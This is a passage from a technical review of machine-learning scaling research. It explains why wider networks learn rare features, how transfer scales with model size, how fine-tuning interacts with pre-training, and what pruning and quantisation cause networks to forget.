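The networks also differed in how well they did the original task. The narrowest failed to fit 13% of their training images, and the half-width networks, which fitted nearly all of them, showed no gap in features. The researchers looked for cases in which width improves accuracy. In their first experiments on text, narrow models did about as well as wide ones, so the researchers removed the layer that turns words into vectors and gave the models a pretrained network's representations as input.

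Why would hundreds of narrow networks miss something that one wide network learns? Duzgun and colleagues illustrate one possibility with an artificial task. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, which are each +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of

s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅.

A network that detects only s₁ is right 75% of the time. One that detects s₃ and s₄ but not s₅ does no better than guessing, so learning only part of the product does not improve accuracy. The parity task of Michaud and colleagues was hard for the same reason. Networks with at least 10,000 units in the first layer solved the task perfectly, while a set of 300 networks with 100 units each scored about 74%, close to the accuracy that s₁ and s₂ allow.

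In this set-up, a unit can learn a signal only if it responds to it at the start, which is rare. Weight decay shrinks all the units, and one that stops responding is unlikely to recover. A wide network begins with many units for every signal, and enough of them survive until the product starts to improve its predictions, while a narrow network begins with very few and loses them. Pooling comes too late to help, because the network needs all three signals at once during training. The researchers chose the initial weights and the units' thresholds to create this situation, and it may not be why narrow ResNets miss features.

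### Frequency times strength

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a fuller account of which features a network needs extra width for. They begin with a common formula for how a language model's loss L depends on its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = L₀ + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>.

Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave the second. With their value of 0.46 for α, a model one tenth the size of another has about 2.9 (10<sup>0.46</sup>) times as much of this size-related loss, no matter how long it trains. They caution that the power law may not hold when extrapolated this far. The formula doesn't show which parts of the text account for the loss.

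To find out, they studied a small linear network that learns several tasks at once. The tasks share a hidden layer of N units, and each has its own output weights. Task k makes up a share π<sub>k</sub> of the training examples. Its answers depend on several features of the input, and feature j has a strength λ<sub>k,j</sub>, which is the amount of error that the network removes by representing it. Huang and colleagues define the feature's utility as

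u<sub>k,j</sub> = π<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k,j</sub>

and prove that the network with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility. The remaining error on a task is the sum of the strengths of its missing features.

Suppose tasks A, B and C make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the data, and each depends on two features, one of strength 1 and one of strength 0.25.

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility | Smallest width that includes it |
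|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 0.70 × 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B, strong | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| A, weak | 0.70 × 0.25 | 0.175 | 3 |
| B, weak | 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 |
| C, strong | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| C, weak | 0.05 × 0.25 | 0.0125 | 6 |

A network of width 3 learns nothing about task C. Its error on C is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, the same as if it always gave the average answer. Two units would solve C perfectly, so the network has room for the task, but using a unit for C would increase its average loss. The smallest network that learns any of C has width 5.

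Changing the data can have the same effect as widening the network. If C's share rose from 5% to 20% and the other two shrank in proportion, C's strong feature would have a utility of 0.2, A's weak feature would fall to about 0.15, and a network of width 3 would include C. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may sometimes be more efficient than enlarging the model.

The experiments with 32 tasks followed the rule closely. Networks did not learn the excluded tasks when trained for longer. After a million steps, ten times the usual number, their errors on those tasks were still close to what they would get by always giving the average answer. The researchers also varied complexity, the number of features a task's strength is spread over. At the same frequency, a more complex task has lower utility per feature, so it needs a wider network. When the tasks differed in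 complexity, frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which features appeared, but utility did.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a similar threshold for language models that train on web text mixed with a small dataset full of facts. It compares the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes an item only if it is worth the space. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of the mixture, the model makes the best use of its limited capacity by learning none of the facts. One of the paper's remedies is to train on a random subset of the factual dataset. If the dataset's share of the mixture stays the same, each remaining fact appears more often, and some may then cross the threshold.

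### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The utility rule describes the best network of a given width, but training also has to find that network. A task that makes up one example in a thousand contributes very little to each training step, and a larger network is trained on it no more often than a small one. Huang and colleagues argue that the larger network succeeds because it retains what it learns from one example of the task until the next.

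The common tasks change the shared layer only to the extent that the network still makes errors on them. Their gradient is at most 2√(μ₁δ), where μ₁ is their highest utility and δ is the part of their signal, weighted by frequency, that the network has not yet captured. In the example, a network with at least four units can represent everything that A and B need. Once it does, δ is zero, A and B stop changing the shared layer, and a fifth unit is free for C. With only three units, training on A and B would displace C whenever the layer came to represent it.

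The critical width for a rare feature follows from the same comparison. Rank the common tasks' features by utility, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, and find the first position N at which

μ<sub>N</sub> ≤ π<sub>r</sub> λ<sub>r</sub>,

where π<sub>r</sub> and λ<sub>r</sub> are the frequency and strength of the rare feature. The four features of A and B all have utilities above C's 0.05, and the fifth position is empty, so the critical width is 5.

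A network with a single unit shows how the forgetting happens. Once the unit has settled on the common task, one rare example tilts it slightly towards the rare task. After G further steps on the common task with a learning rate of η, about (1 − 2η)<sup>G</sup> of the tilt remains. If η is 0.01, about 82% remains after 10 steps and 13% after 100. If the next rare example arrives after 500 steps, almost none of the tilt is left to build on.

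Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then putting many examples of it into one batch, which kept the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks improved on the task at each of these batches, then lost nearly all the gain. The widest networks kept enough of the gain to build on. Networks of medium width learned the task only when the gaps were short. Longer gaps did some harm at every width. The utility rule alone would not predict this, because it depends only on how often a task occurs overall.

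### Rare tasks in language models

To see whether language models behave in the same way, Huang and colleagues trained models of an open design, OLMo, at five sizes labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B. The models actually have from about 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters. They differ mostly in width, although the smallest also has 8 layers instead of 16. The researchers trained all of them on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of text.

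The researchers added two invented tasks to the text. They picked 100 tokens at random and gave each a secret value from 0 to 99. Each example of the comparison task consists of two of these tokens followed by a third that indicates whether the first value is lower than the second. For instance, "pony" is the token for "true", so "address analyze pony" means that "address" has a lower value than "analyze". In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half for testing. A model can do well on the test pairs only if it has learned the hidden values or something equivalent.

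Across runs, the tasks' frequency ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ examples per token. In the comparison runs, a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to one example in each batch of about 4 million tokens. Over 50,000 batches, each of the 5,000 training pairs would appear about ten times at that frequency, and about once at the lowest frequency.

The larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than the smaller models did. This was true on the test pairs as well as the training pairs, so the larger models had not simply memorised examples. Only larger models trained relatively often on the addition task showed grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and much later begins to get new ones right. The models learned the comparison task less well when the researchers presented the same number of examples in larger but less frequent groups, up to 100 examples every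 100 batches.

One of their analyses compares models at the same loss on ordinary text, which resembles a comparison at equal task accuracy. When the comparison task had a frequency between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models with the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size, although the larger models got there with less data. At 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off, one size after another, while the larger models continued to improve. Two models can therefore predict ordinary text equally well even though only one has learned a rare skill, and a developer could not tell them apart by their general loss. Larger models also did better on the task at this frequency for the same amount of computation.

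The researchers then looked for the features behind these results and found a single direction in the first layer of a model that had learned the comparison task which put the 100 tokens in order. To check that the model used this direction, they replaced one token's value along it with another token's, and the model's answer changed to match in 96% of cases. At a fixed frequency, larger models represented this order more clearly, and also the periodic patterns that models use for the addition task.

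The evidence for interference is less direct. Huang and colleagues selected the first-layer units most involved in the comparison task and measured the cosine similarity between the task's gradient and the gradient from ordinary text. A value of 0 means the two are at right angles, so a small step for one has no immediate effect on the other. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the 1B model. They interpret the higher value as interference. But a positive similarity would by itself mean that training on ordinary text helped with the task, so their argument depends on how much the similarity varied from batch to batch. Unrelated gradients also tend to be closer to right angles in wider layers, whether or not tasks compete. The better evidence for forgetting is that performance on tasks fell when their examples came in widely spaced groups.

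The 4B model was trained on about 45 tokens per parameter, roughly a fifth of the ratio for Llama 3-70B. Huang and colleagues say they have not tested larger models or models trained for much longer relative to their size. They give three explanations, which are interference, that larger models can represent more, and that larger models learn more from each example.

Results on ordinary text weakly support this too. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the Llama and OLMo families. In both families, the larger model was better at predicting unusual styles, such as vernacular and non-standard spellings. However, the smaller Llama model did better on some sequences of tabs, and the comparison does not measure how often each style appeared in the training data.

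### Rare in the data or absent from it

The comparison and addition tasks were rare, but every model's training data included correct examples of them. The gender classifier's training data had no race labels. In the utility formula, a task that never appears in training has a frequency of 0, so its features have a utility of 0 and a network would not learn them at any width.

Networks do contain features of absent tasks, so the rule is incomplete. Some of these features are probably left over from the untrained network, as perhaps the irrelevant letter is in Ravichander and colleagues' larger networks. Others may be shared between a trained task and an absent one. Huang and colleagues rule this out in their linear model by giving every task separate features, but their formula for the loss can be extended to cover it. If two tasks share a feature, its utilities for the two tasks add up.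 In the example, if B and C shared their strong feature, its utility would be 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3, and a network of width 2 would include it. A task D that depended on this feature could then also be read from the network, even though D was absent from training. Wider networks would make more absent tasks readable in this way, but only those that share features with a trained task.

Some skills that a developer might call unintended are rare in a language model's training text, and others are absent from it. If the text contains even a few examples of a skill, the utility rule applies whether or not the developer wanted the skill, and a large enough model may learn it. A smaller model trained on the same text could then be a misleading guide to what the larger one can do. If the text contains no examples, a larger model can acquire the skill only from parts it learned for other purposes, and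 the experiments on rare tasks do not show how often that happens.

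## How transfer to new tasks changes with model size

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much features learned on one task help language models of different sizes learn another. They pre-trained transformers on 24 billion characters of English text, fine-tuned them on Python programs, and compared them with transformers of the same sizes trained only on Python.

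### Transfer as an amount of data

Suppose a model trained from random weights needs 51 million characters of Python to predict new Python as well as a pre-trained model of the same size fine-tuned on 1 million. The effective data transferred, D<sub>T</sub>, is the difference of 50 million characters. Because the two models are the same size, D<sub>T</sub> should not include the general advantages of size.

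Hernandez and colleagues found that a power law describes the results well when Python is scarce:

D<sub>T</sub> = k · D<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> · N<sup>β</sup>.

D<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. The constants depend on the pre-training data.

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
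|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a model with 40 million parameters trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python, D<sub>F</sub><sup>α</sup> is about 9.7 and N<sup>β</sup> is about 774, so D<sub>T</sub> is about 142 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. In the researchers' graph, the ratio for this case is roughly 1,000, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two. With the second row's constants, D<sub>T</sub> would be about 550 million characters.

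A model ten times as large would have 2.4 times (10<sup>0.38</sup>) as much effective data transferred (D<sub>T</sub>), or about 340 million characters. Ten times as much fine-tuning data would raise D<sub>T</sub> only 1.5 times, so the ratio of D<sub>T</sub> to fine-tuning data would fall from 475 to 72. Pre-training therefore helps most when there are few examples of the new task. With little Python data, the models that started from random weights stopped improving as they got larger, while the pre-trained ones kept improving.

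The law holds only when the fine-tuning data is at most a tenth of what a model of that size would need to reach 99% of its performance with unlimited Python data. Beyond that range, pre-training can even reduce performance. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from random weights if they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and say that better tuning might have avoided it. They took their training settings from earlier work on English text, and training on the smallest datasets ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise.

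Another concern is that the English text contained some Python. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers then added that much Python to the pre-training data, which should have doubled the effective amount of Python if the models had been learning only from stray programs. It rose to 4.5 times its original value, and they concluded that most of the original benefit came from English. This inference is not secure, because the added Python was evidently worth about 3.5 times its own size. At that rate, stray Python making up less than 0.1% of the text would explain the original figure.

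### Does the law hold elsewhere?

The exponent for model size does not hold for every kind of model. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to transformers trained to recognise six heart conditions from electrocardiograms. The exponent for model size was negative on all six new tasks, so pre-training saved relatively more data for smaller models. The exponent for fine-tuning data was 0.42 for a task very different from the original one, but between 1.78 and 2.59 for three similar tasks. An exponent above 1 means that the multiplier grows as data accumulates, the opposite of the result for Python. This growth presumably cannot continue for long, and the fits may describe only a narrow range.

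The narrow training objective probably accounts for part of the difference. In the same study, transformers trained to fill in hidden heartbeats improved more on new tasks as they got larger than transformers trained on the six labels did. For the label-trained transformers, the fitted curves put the best size for predicting a patient's sex or death at under 100,000 parameters.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, trained image models with 2.5 to 38 million parameters and measured their performance after fine-tuning, but did not compare them with models trained from scratch. They modelled the error on new tasks as a sum of separate terms for pre-training data, model size and fine-tuning data. Pre-training data mattered most, followed by model size. We cannot tell from their formula whether a larger model does better because it transfers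 more or because it would have done better even without pre-training. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* separates these effects by comparing pre-trained models with models of the same size trained from scratch.

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, reviews experiments on bilingual language models in which the order was reversed, with model size helping more than pre-training data. He had planned to include model size in his own study but found that it would take too many training runs. He instead fine-tuned 15 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of one model with 2.8 billion parameters, and fitted the loss as

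L = (A·p<sup>−α</sup> + G) · f<sup>−β</sup> + E,

where p is the number of pre-training steps, f the amount of fine-tuning data and E the lowest possible loss. G, the transfer gap, is what unlimited pre-training would leave for fine-tuning to remove. It was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers, 0.55 for the genome of a cat and 2.57 for invented biographies. One would hardly expect a language model to be closer to cat DNA than to biographies. Barnett suggests that the genome simply has little structure for a model to learn, so the gap seems to depend on how much there is to learn as well as on how similar the data are.

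Researchers still use the idea of effective data. For example, *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to estimate how much examples from other subjects are worth when a developer fine-tunes a model on a mixture. But no established law describes how transfer grows with model size across tasks and kinds of training.

### Equal loss, unequal transfer

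In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) compared language models with the same pre-training loss to test whether larger models transfer better only because they predict their pre-training text better.

They generated artificial text from three sources whose true probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a simple process with hidden states, and the language model OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. These probabilities gave them the lowest loss any model could reach. They then trained models of increasing size to fill in missing tokens until the loss was close to this minimum, where all the models make nearly the same predictions.

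The larger models still transferred better. With the encoder frozen, greater model size improved a linear classifier's performance on new tasks by 6.9% on the grammar data, 4.5% on the hidden-state data and 2.0% on the OPT data. One new task was to identify the grammatical category of part of a sentence. Some of the gain may come from the larger models' longer vectors, as in the frozen-encoder experiments on width.

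Two comparisons at a fixed size avoid this problem. In the first, a model's accuracy on new tasks kept rising with further training after its loss had levelled off. The second compared an ordinary 235-million-parameter model with one trained with an extra objective designed to spoil transfer. Their losses were almost the same, at 3.204 and 3.206, but the ordinary model scored 49.2% on one of the grammar tasks and the other scored 42.3%. A classifier given the true probabilities scored only 39.7%, so predicting the text perfectly does not guarantee features that suit another task.

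Liu and colleagues connect these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. They measure it by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Suppose a model has two weights, and moving them by a and b from a minimum raises the loss by ½(8a² + 2b²). The trace is then 10, and moving both weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05. At a flatter minimum, where the loss rises by ½(a² + b²), the trace is 2 and the same move raises the loss by 0.01.

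On the grammar data, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, while accuracy on a new task rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. A larger network can copy a smaller one exactly by duplicating its units, so its flattest solution is at least as flat as the smaller network's. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the randomness of training on small batches moves a network towards flatter solutions once it has reached the minimum loss. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but they trained their models with AdamW.

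A flatter solution has been proved to transfer better in one case, where a small transformer must fill in a missing bracket in a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The transformer can subtract one count from the other using two units, or combine a large number of random features that happen to give the right answers. Both methods are perfect on this task, but the first is flatter because the random features in the second partly cancel one another, and small changes to the weights upset that balance. The first method also works on the new task, where the strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

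The evidence linking flatness to transfer is generally correlational. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, point out that Liu and colleagues give no formal bound on performance on new tasks. They propose a related measure, free energy, which is low when many weight settings near the trained ones perform well. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the data differ, low free energy on the pre-training data implies low free energy on the new task. In their experiments, which varied settings such as learning rate and batch size, lower free energy on the pre-training data was also associated with better accuracy after fine-tuning.

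The equal-loss comparison used artificial data, which limits what it can show about current language models. Liu and colleagues say it was too expensive to bring models close to the minimum loss on real text at large scale. For the grammar and hidden-state data, the new tasks also used text from the same source as pre-training. The results show that larger models can transfer better without having a lower loss, but not how much of the advantage of larger real models arises this way.

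### Fine-tuning with 200 numbers

Another way to measure transfer is to ask how much of a model has to change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, allow fine-tuning to adjust only a few numbers, each of which moves all the model's weights at once in a fixed random direction. In its simplest form,

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

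where θ₀ contains the pre-trained weights, v contains d adjustable numbers, and P is a random matrix that converts them into a change for every weight. With d = 2, fine-tuning could choose how far to move along two random directions and nothing else.

The researchers repeat the training with different values of d and look for the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. They call this value the intrinsic dimension. If ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. On a balanced two-way task, where guessing would give 50%, that target is only about three quarters of the gain over guessing, so the standard is looser than it sounds.

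RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, needed 207 numbers to reach the target on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896. BERT-Large also needed fewer than BERT-Base, with 1,037 compared to 1,608. These figures come from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer. Without that adjustment, BERT-Large needed more than BERT-Base, with 2,493 compared to 1,861.

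Across more than a dozen existing models, those with more parameters generally had a lower intrinsic dimension on MRPC, and the same trend held on other datasets. But the models also differed in training data and objectives. Training one design at many sizes would have been a better test but cost too much.

### Stored features or easier optimisation?

Most of what RoBERTa-Large needs to recognise paraphrases must come from its existing weights. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up 828 bytes, which would be enough to memorise the yes-or-no labels of MRPC's 3,700 training examples. But memorised labels would not help with the new sentences used for evaluation.

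But those weights may hold only general features of sentence meaning, and a few random directions in a larger network might offer more ways to combine them. Flatness could also make optimisation easier, because the weights can move further before they damage features the new task needs.

Aghajanyan and colleagues show that pre-training lowers intrinsic dimension even when model size is fixed. They retrained RoBERTa-Base and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks after every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily, although the model never saw those tasks during pre-training. Having many parameters therefore does not fully explain the low dimension. The experiment does not explain why larger models have even lower intrinsic dimensions.

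It would help to separate the explanations if MRPC were given random labels and we measured how many numbers each model needed to fit them. If larger models also needed fewer numbers for random labels, much of their advantage would come from easier optimisation. If they needed fewer only for the real labels, relevant features would be the better explanation. Control tasks for probes rely on the same reasoning.

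In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) use no optimisation at all. They add random noise to every weight of a pre-trained language model and test whether its score on a task improves. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved the score rose steadily with model size. A change that helped with one task often hurt others, and this specialisation also increased with size.

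They turned this into a fine-tuning method. In one experiment on arithmetic puzzles, they made 5,000 random versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, kept those that did best on training examples, and combined their answers by vote. Across several tasks and models, a vote among 50 versions mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation, although answering took 50 times as much computation. Choosing one version out of 5,000 provides only about 12 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 5,000), and choosing 50 provides about 400. Neither is enough to describe a method of reasoning, so the selected versions must be using abilities the model already had.

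Those abilities may be less impressive than they look. Gan and Isola attribute the improvement partly to better reasoning and partly to better answer formatting. Twelve bits could easily be enough to pick a version that writes its answer where the scoring program expects it. Moving the cut-off in the logic experiment also raised the score without adding any ability.

They also trained a small network to continue curves and then added noise to its weights. Without pre-training, none of the noisy versions came close to continuing a straight line correctly. After pre-training on several kinds of curve, some did. After pre-training on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, and noise could not improve it. The nearby solutions therefore came from training on varied curves that included straight lines. As with the rare tasks added to ordinary text, large language models may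 have such solutions nearby because their training data contained something similar.

### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

More pre-training can make transfer worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was worse by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on general benchmarks, and did about as well as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

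The problem did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, or these may not have been trained for long enough to show it. OLMo-1B began to show it at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens has had only about 430 per parameter. If the problem depends on this ratio, it would appear in the larger model at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had nearly 1,900 per parameter.

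The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. The longer a model had trained, the more its predictions of ordinary web text worsened when a fixed amount of random noise was added to its weights. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, longer training improved the model by more than it increased this damage, but eventually the added damage was greater than the improvement.

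A linear network shows how this can happen. It learns strong features first and weaker ones later. If each layer has d × d weights and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning another feature of strength σ makes the network perform worse once the noise is applied whenever σ is below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 would improve the undisturbed network, but the added sensitivity to noise would outweigh that improvement.

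Fine-tuning damaged old abilities more consistently than it prevented new learning. With the best learning rate for each new task, very long pre-training worsened the small models' results on two of the tasks, and it worsened their predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of them. Longer pre-training did not reduce OLMo-1B's performance on a new task involving images, although its scores on some general benchmarks got worse. A smaller learning rate can limit the damage, but it may stop the model from learning the new task well.

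These results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models transferred better when they trained for longer. Springer and colleagues reply that those models had reached their minimum loss, which rarely happens with training on web text. The difference in method may also matter. Many of the results in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* come from classifiers attached to frozen models, where sensitivity to weight changes has no effect because the weights stay fixed. A heavily trained model could therefore contain better features for a new task and still lose more of its old abilities during fine-tuning.

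## What a network loses when it is pruned or quantised to save space

Springer and colleagues added random noise to trained weights and found that it damaged abilities more easily after long training. Pruning and quantisation also disturb trained weights, but developers choose the changes to preserve performance on the original task. This does not protect features the task does not use. The effect on those features depends on how the network spreads information over its units and weights.

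### Units that can go

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of unit that a network can do without. Deleting a prunable unit hardly changes the network's output. A redundant unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer, so a smaller network without it could do the same job if the remaining units had different outgoing weights.

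Suppose a narrow network has one unit with activity u and an outgoing weight of 1, so its output is u. The table shows three two-unit networks that compute the same output. The activity v is unrelated to u.

| Activities | Outgoing weights | Output | Output without the second unit | Second unit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, u | 1, 0 | u | u | prunable and redundant |
| u, v | 1, 0 | u | u | prunable only |
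| u, u | 5.5, −4.5 | u | 5.5u | redundant only |

Deleting the second unit removes information only from the network in the second row. Its output never depended on v, so accuracy on the task stays the same, but a probe can no longer read v. In the other two rows, the remaining unit still carries u.

Casper and colleagues counted prunable units by deleting units at random and recording how many they could remove while the predicted label stayed the same for 80% of test images. They counted redundant units using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. If 60 directions account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 units, the layer has 40 redundant units by this measure.

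In experiments on image classifiers with widths from a quarter of the usual size to four times that size, doubling the width almost always more than doubled the number of prunable units, redundant units or both. The number of units that were neither also grew, but more slowly. For example, if 40 of 100 units are prunable and doubling the width raises that number to 100, the number of other units rises from 60 to 100.

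In AlexNets that started with small random weights, much of the extra width became prunable, while larger starting weights produced more redundancy. Prunable and redundant units also appeared in networks trained on random labels, so their presence does not mean that a network will do well on new images.

These measures can miss weak features. A feature that accounts for 1% of a layer's variation falls within the 5% that the redundancy count ignores, and one that never affects the label doesn't affect the prunability count. A unit that either measure counts as unnecessary may therefore still hold information that a probe could use.

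### Random units that stand in for a layer

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues tested whether part of a layer is enough for new tasks. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, picked a random 20% of the 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, and trained a linear probe on those units to classify CIFAR-10 images. The probe's accuracy was within 5% of the accuracy of a probe that used the whole layer.

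They define diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − f/n,

where n is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen units that reaches a set share of the whole layer's accuracy, on average. With that share set at 90%, they report the following values.

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
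| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

For ResNet-50, about 205 randomly chosen units are enough to classify pet breeds, but classifying flower species takes about 1,640. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units, and Flowers has 102 classes while Pets has 37. Similarity to the training task may also matter, because most of the pet breeds are ImageNet classes. If so, a layer repeats the features needed for its training task across more units than other features, and deleting units would harm the other features first.

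Different random samples of a layer's units gave nearly the same accuracy, so the information is not concentrated in a few units. When a sample contained more than about 20% of the layer, a probe also did about as well on it as on the same number of principal components, which capture as much of the layer's variation as that many dimensions can.

This redundancy depends on width. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 with only eight units in its last hidden layer, a probe needed more than 90% of them to come close to the full layer's accuracy. Adding dropout during training made almost no difference. When accuracy fell, it fell mostly in a few classes.

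Keeping a random selection of units is good enough only while plenty remain. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, choose units without using labels. They record only whether each unit's activity is positive or negative for each input, then look for the group of units that best preserves the statistics of these patterns. In small networks, including one with 30 hidden units and others trained on shifted handwritten digits, these groups did better than random groups of the same size, most clearly when few units remained.

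In these probing experiments on ResNet-50, every layer below the last stays intact. Developers who prune to save space usually delete weights throughout the network, which may damage features before they reach the last layer.

### The images a pruned network gets wrong

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for effects of compression that average accuracy does not show. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each level of sparsity, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. They also flagged each image whose most common prediction differed between the 30 compressed networks and 30 uncompressed ones.

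| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 | 2,193 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, fixed point | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

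Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the change in accuracy for 170 classes differed from the average change. Among these classes, the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

At the 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance alone, so the table's count of 68 at 30% sparsity is weak evidence of a real effect. Rounding to 16 bits changed accuracy by only 0.03 points, but 2,019 images were flagged. Any two groups of 30 networks may therefore disagree on roughly 2,000 of the 50,000 test images. Against that baseline, the number of flagged images shows a clear effect of pruning only at 70% and 90% sparsity.

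The flagged images were already difficult for ordinary networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the rest. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of flagged images and 9% of others, and found several objects in 59% of flagged images and 40% of others. If a network changes its answer from "canoe" to "paddle" for a photograph that shows both, that is little evidence of forgetting. However, 44% of the flagged images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Networks need detailed features to make these distinctions, and losing those features explains the changed answers for these images better than bad labels do.

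In Hooker and colleagues' tests, quantisation did less damage than pruning for the space it saved, but it did not spread a given loss of accuracy more evenly across classes. Rounding weights from 32 bits to 8 saves 75% of the storage, and it affected 119 classes. Pruning 70% of the weights saves at most 70%, yet the pruned networks were less accurate and had 372 affected classes. At equal accuracy (76.46%), however, rounding affected more classes than pruning did, with 119 against 68. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation causes less uneven harm, but their example compares 8-bit rounding with 90% sparsity, which affected 637 classes and left overall accuracy almost four points lower.

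On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, pruning 90% of the weights significantly affected two of them. This fits the idea that a network can lose more weights without harm when its task needs fewer of them. What a network loses first when compressed also resembles what Huang and colleagues found missing from networks of limited width, which left out features that contributed little to average performance.

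### Does pruning harm transfer?

Two studies seem to disagree about how much pruning harms transfer to new tasks. *Compressing BERT* (Gordon, Duh and Andrews, 2020) found that transfer starts to suffer once a language model loses more than about 40% of its weights. *How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?* (Iofinova, Peste and colleagues, 2021) found that image classifiers can lose 80% to 90% of their weights and transfer as well as before.

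Gordon and colleagues removed the smallest weights from BERT-Base over 10,000 training steps, then continued its original training for another 90,000 steps to recover performance. They fine-tuned the pruned model on five language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

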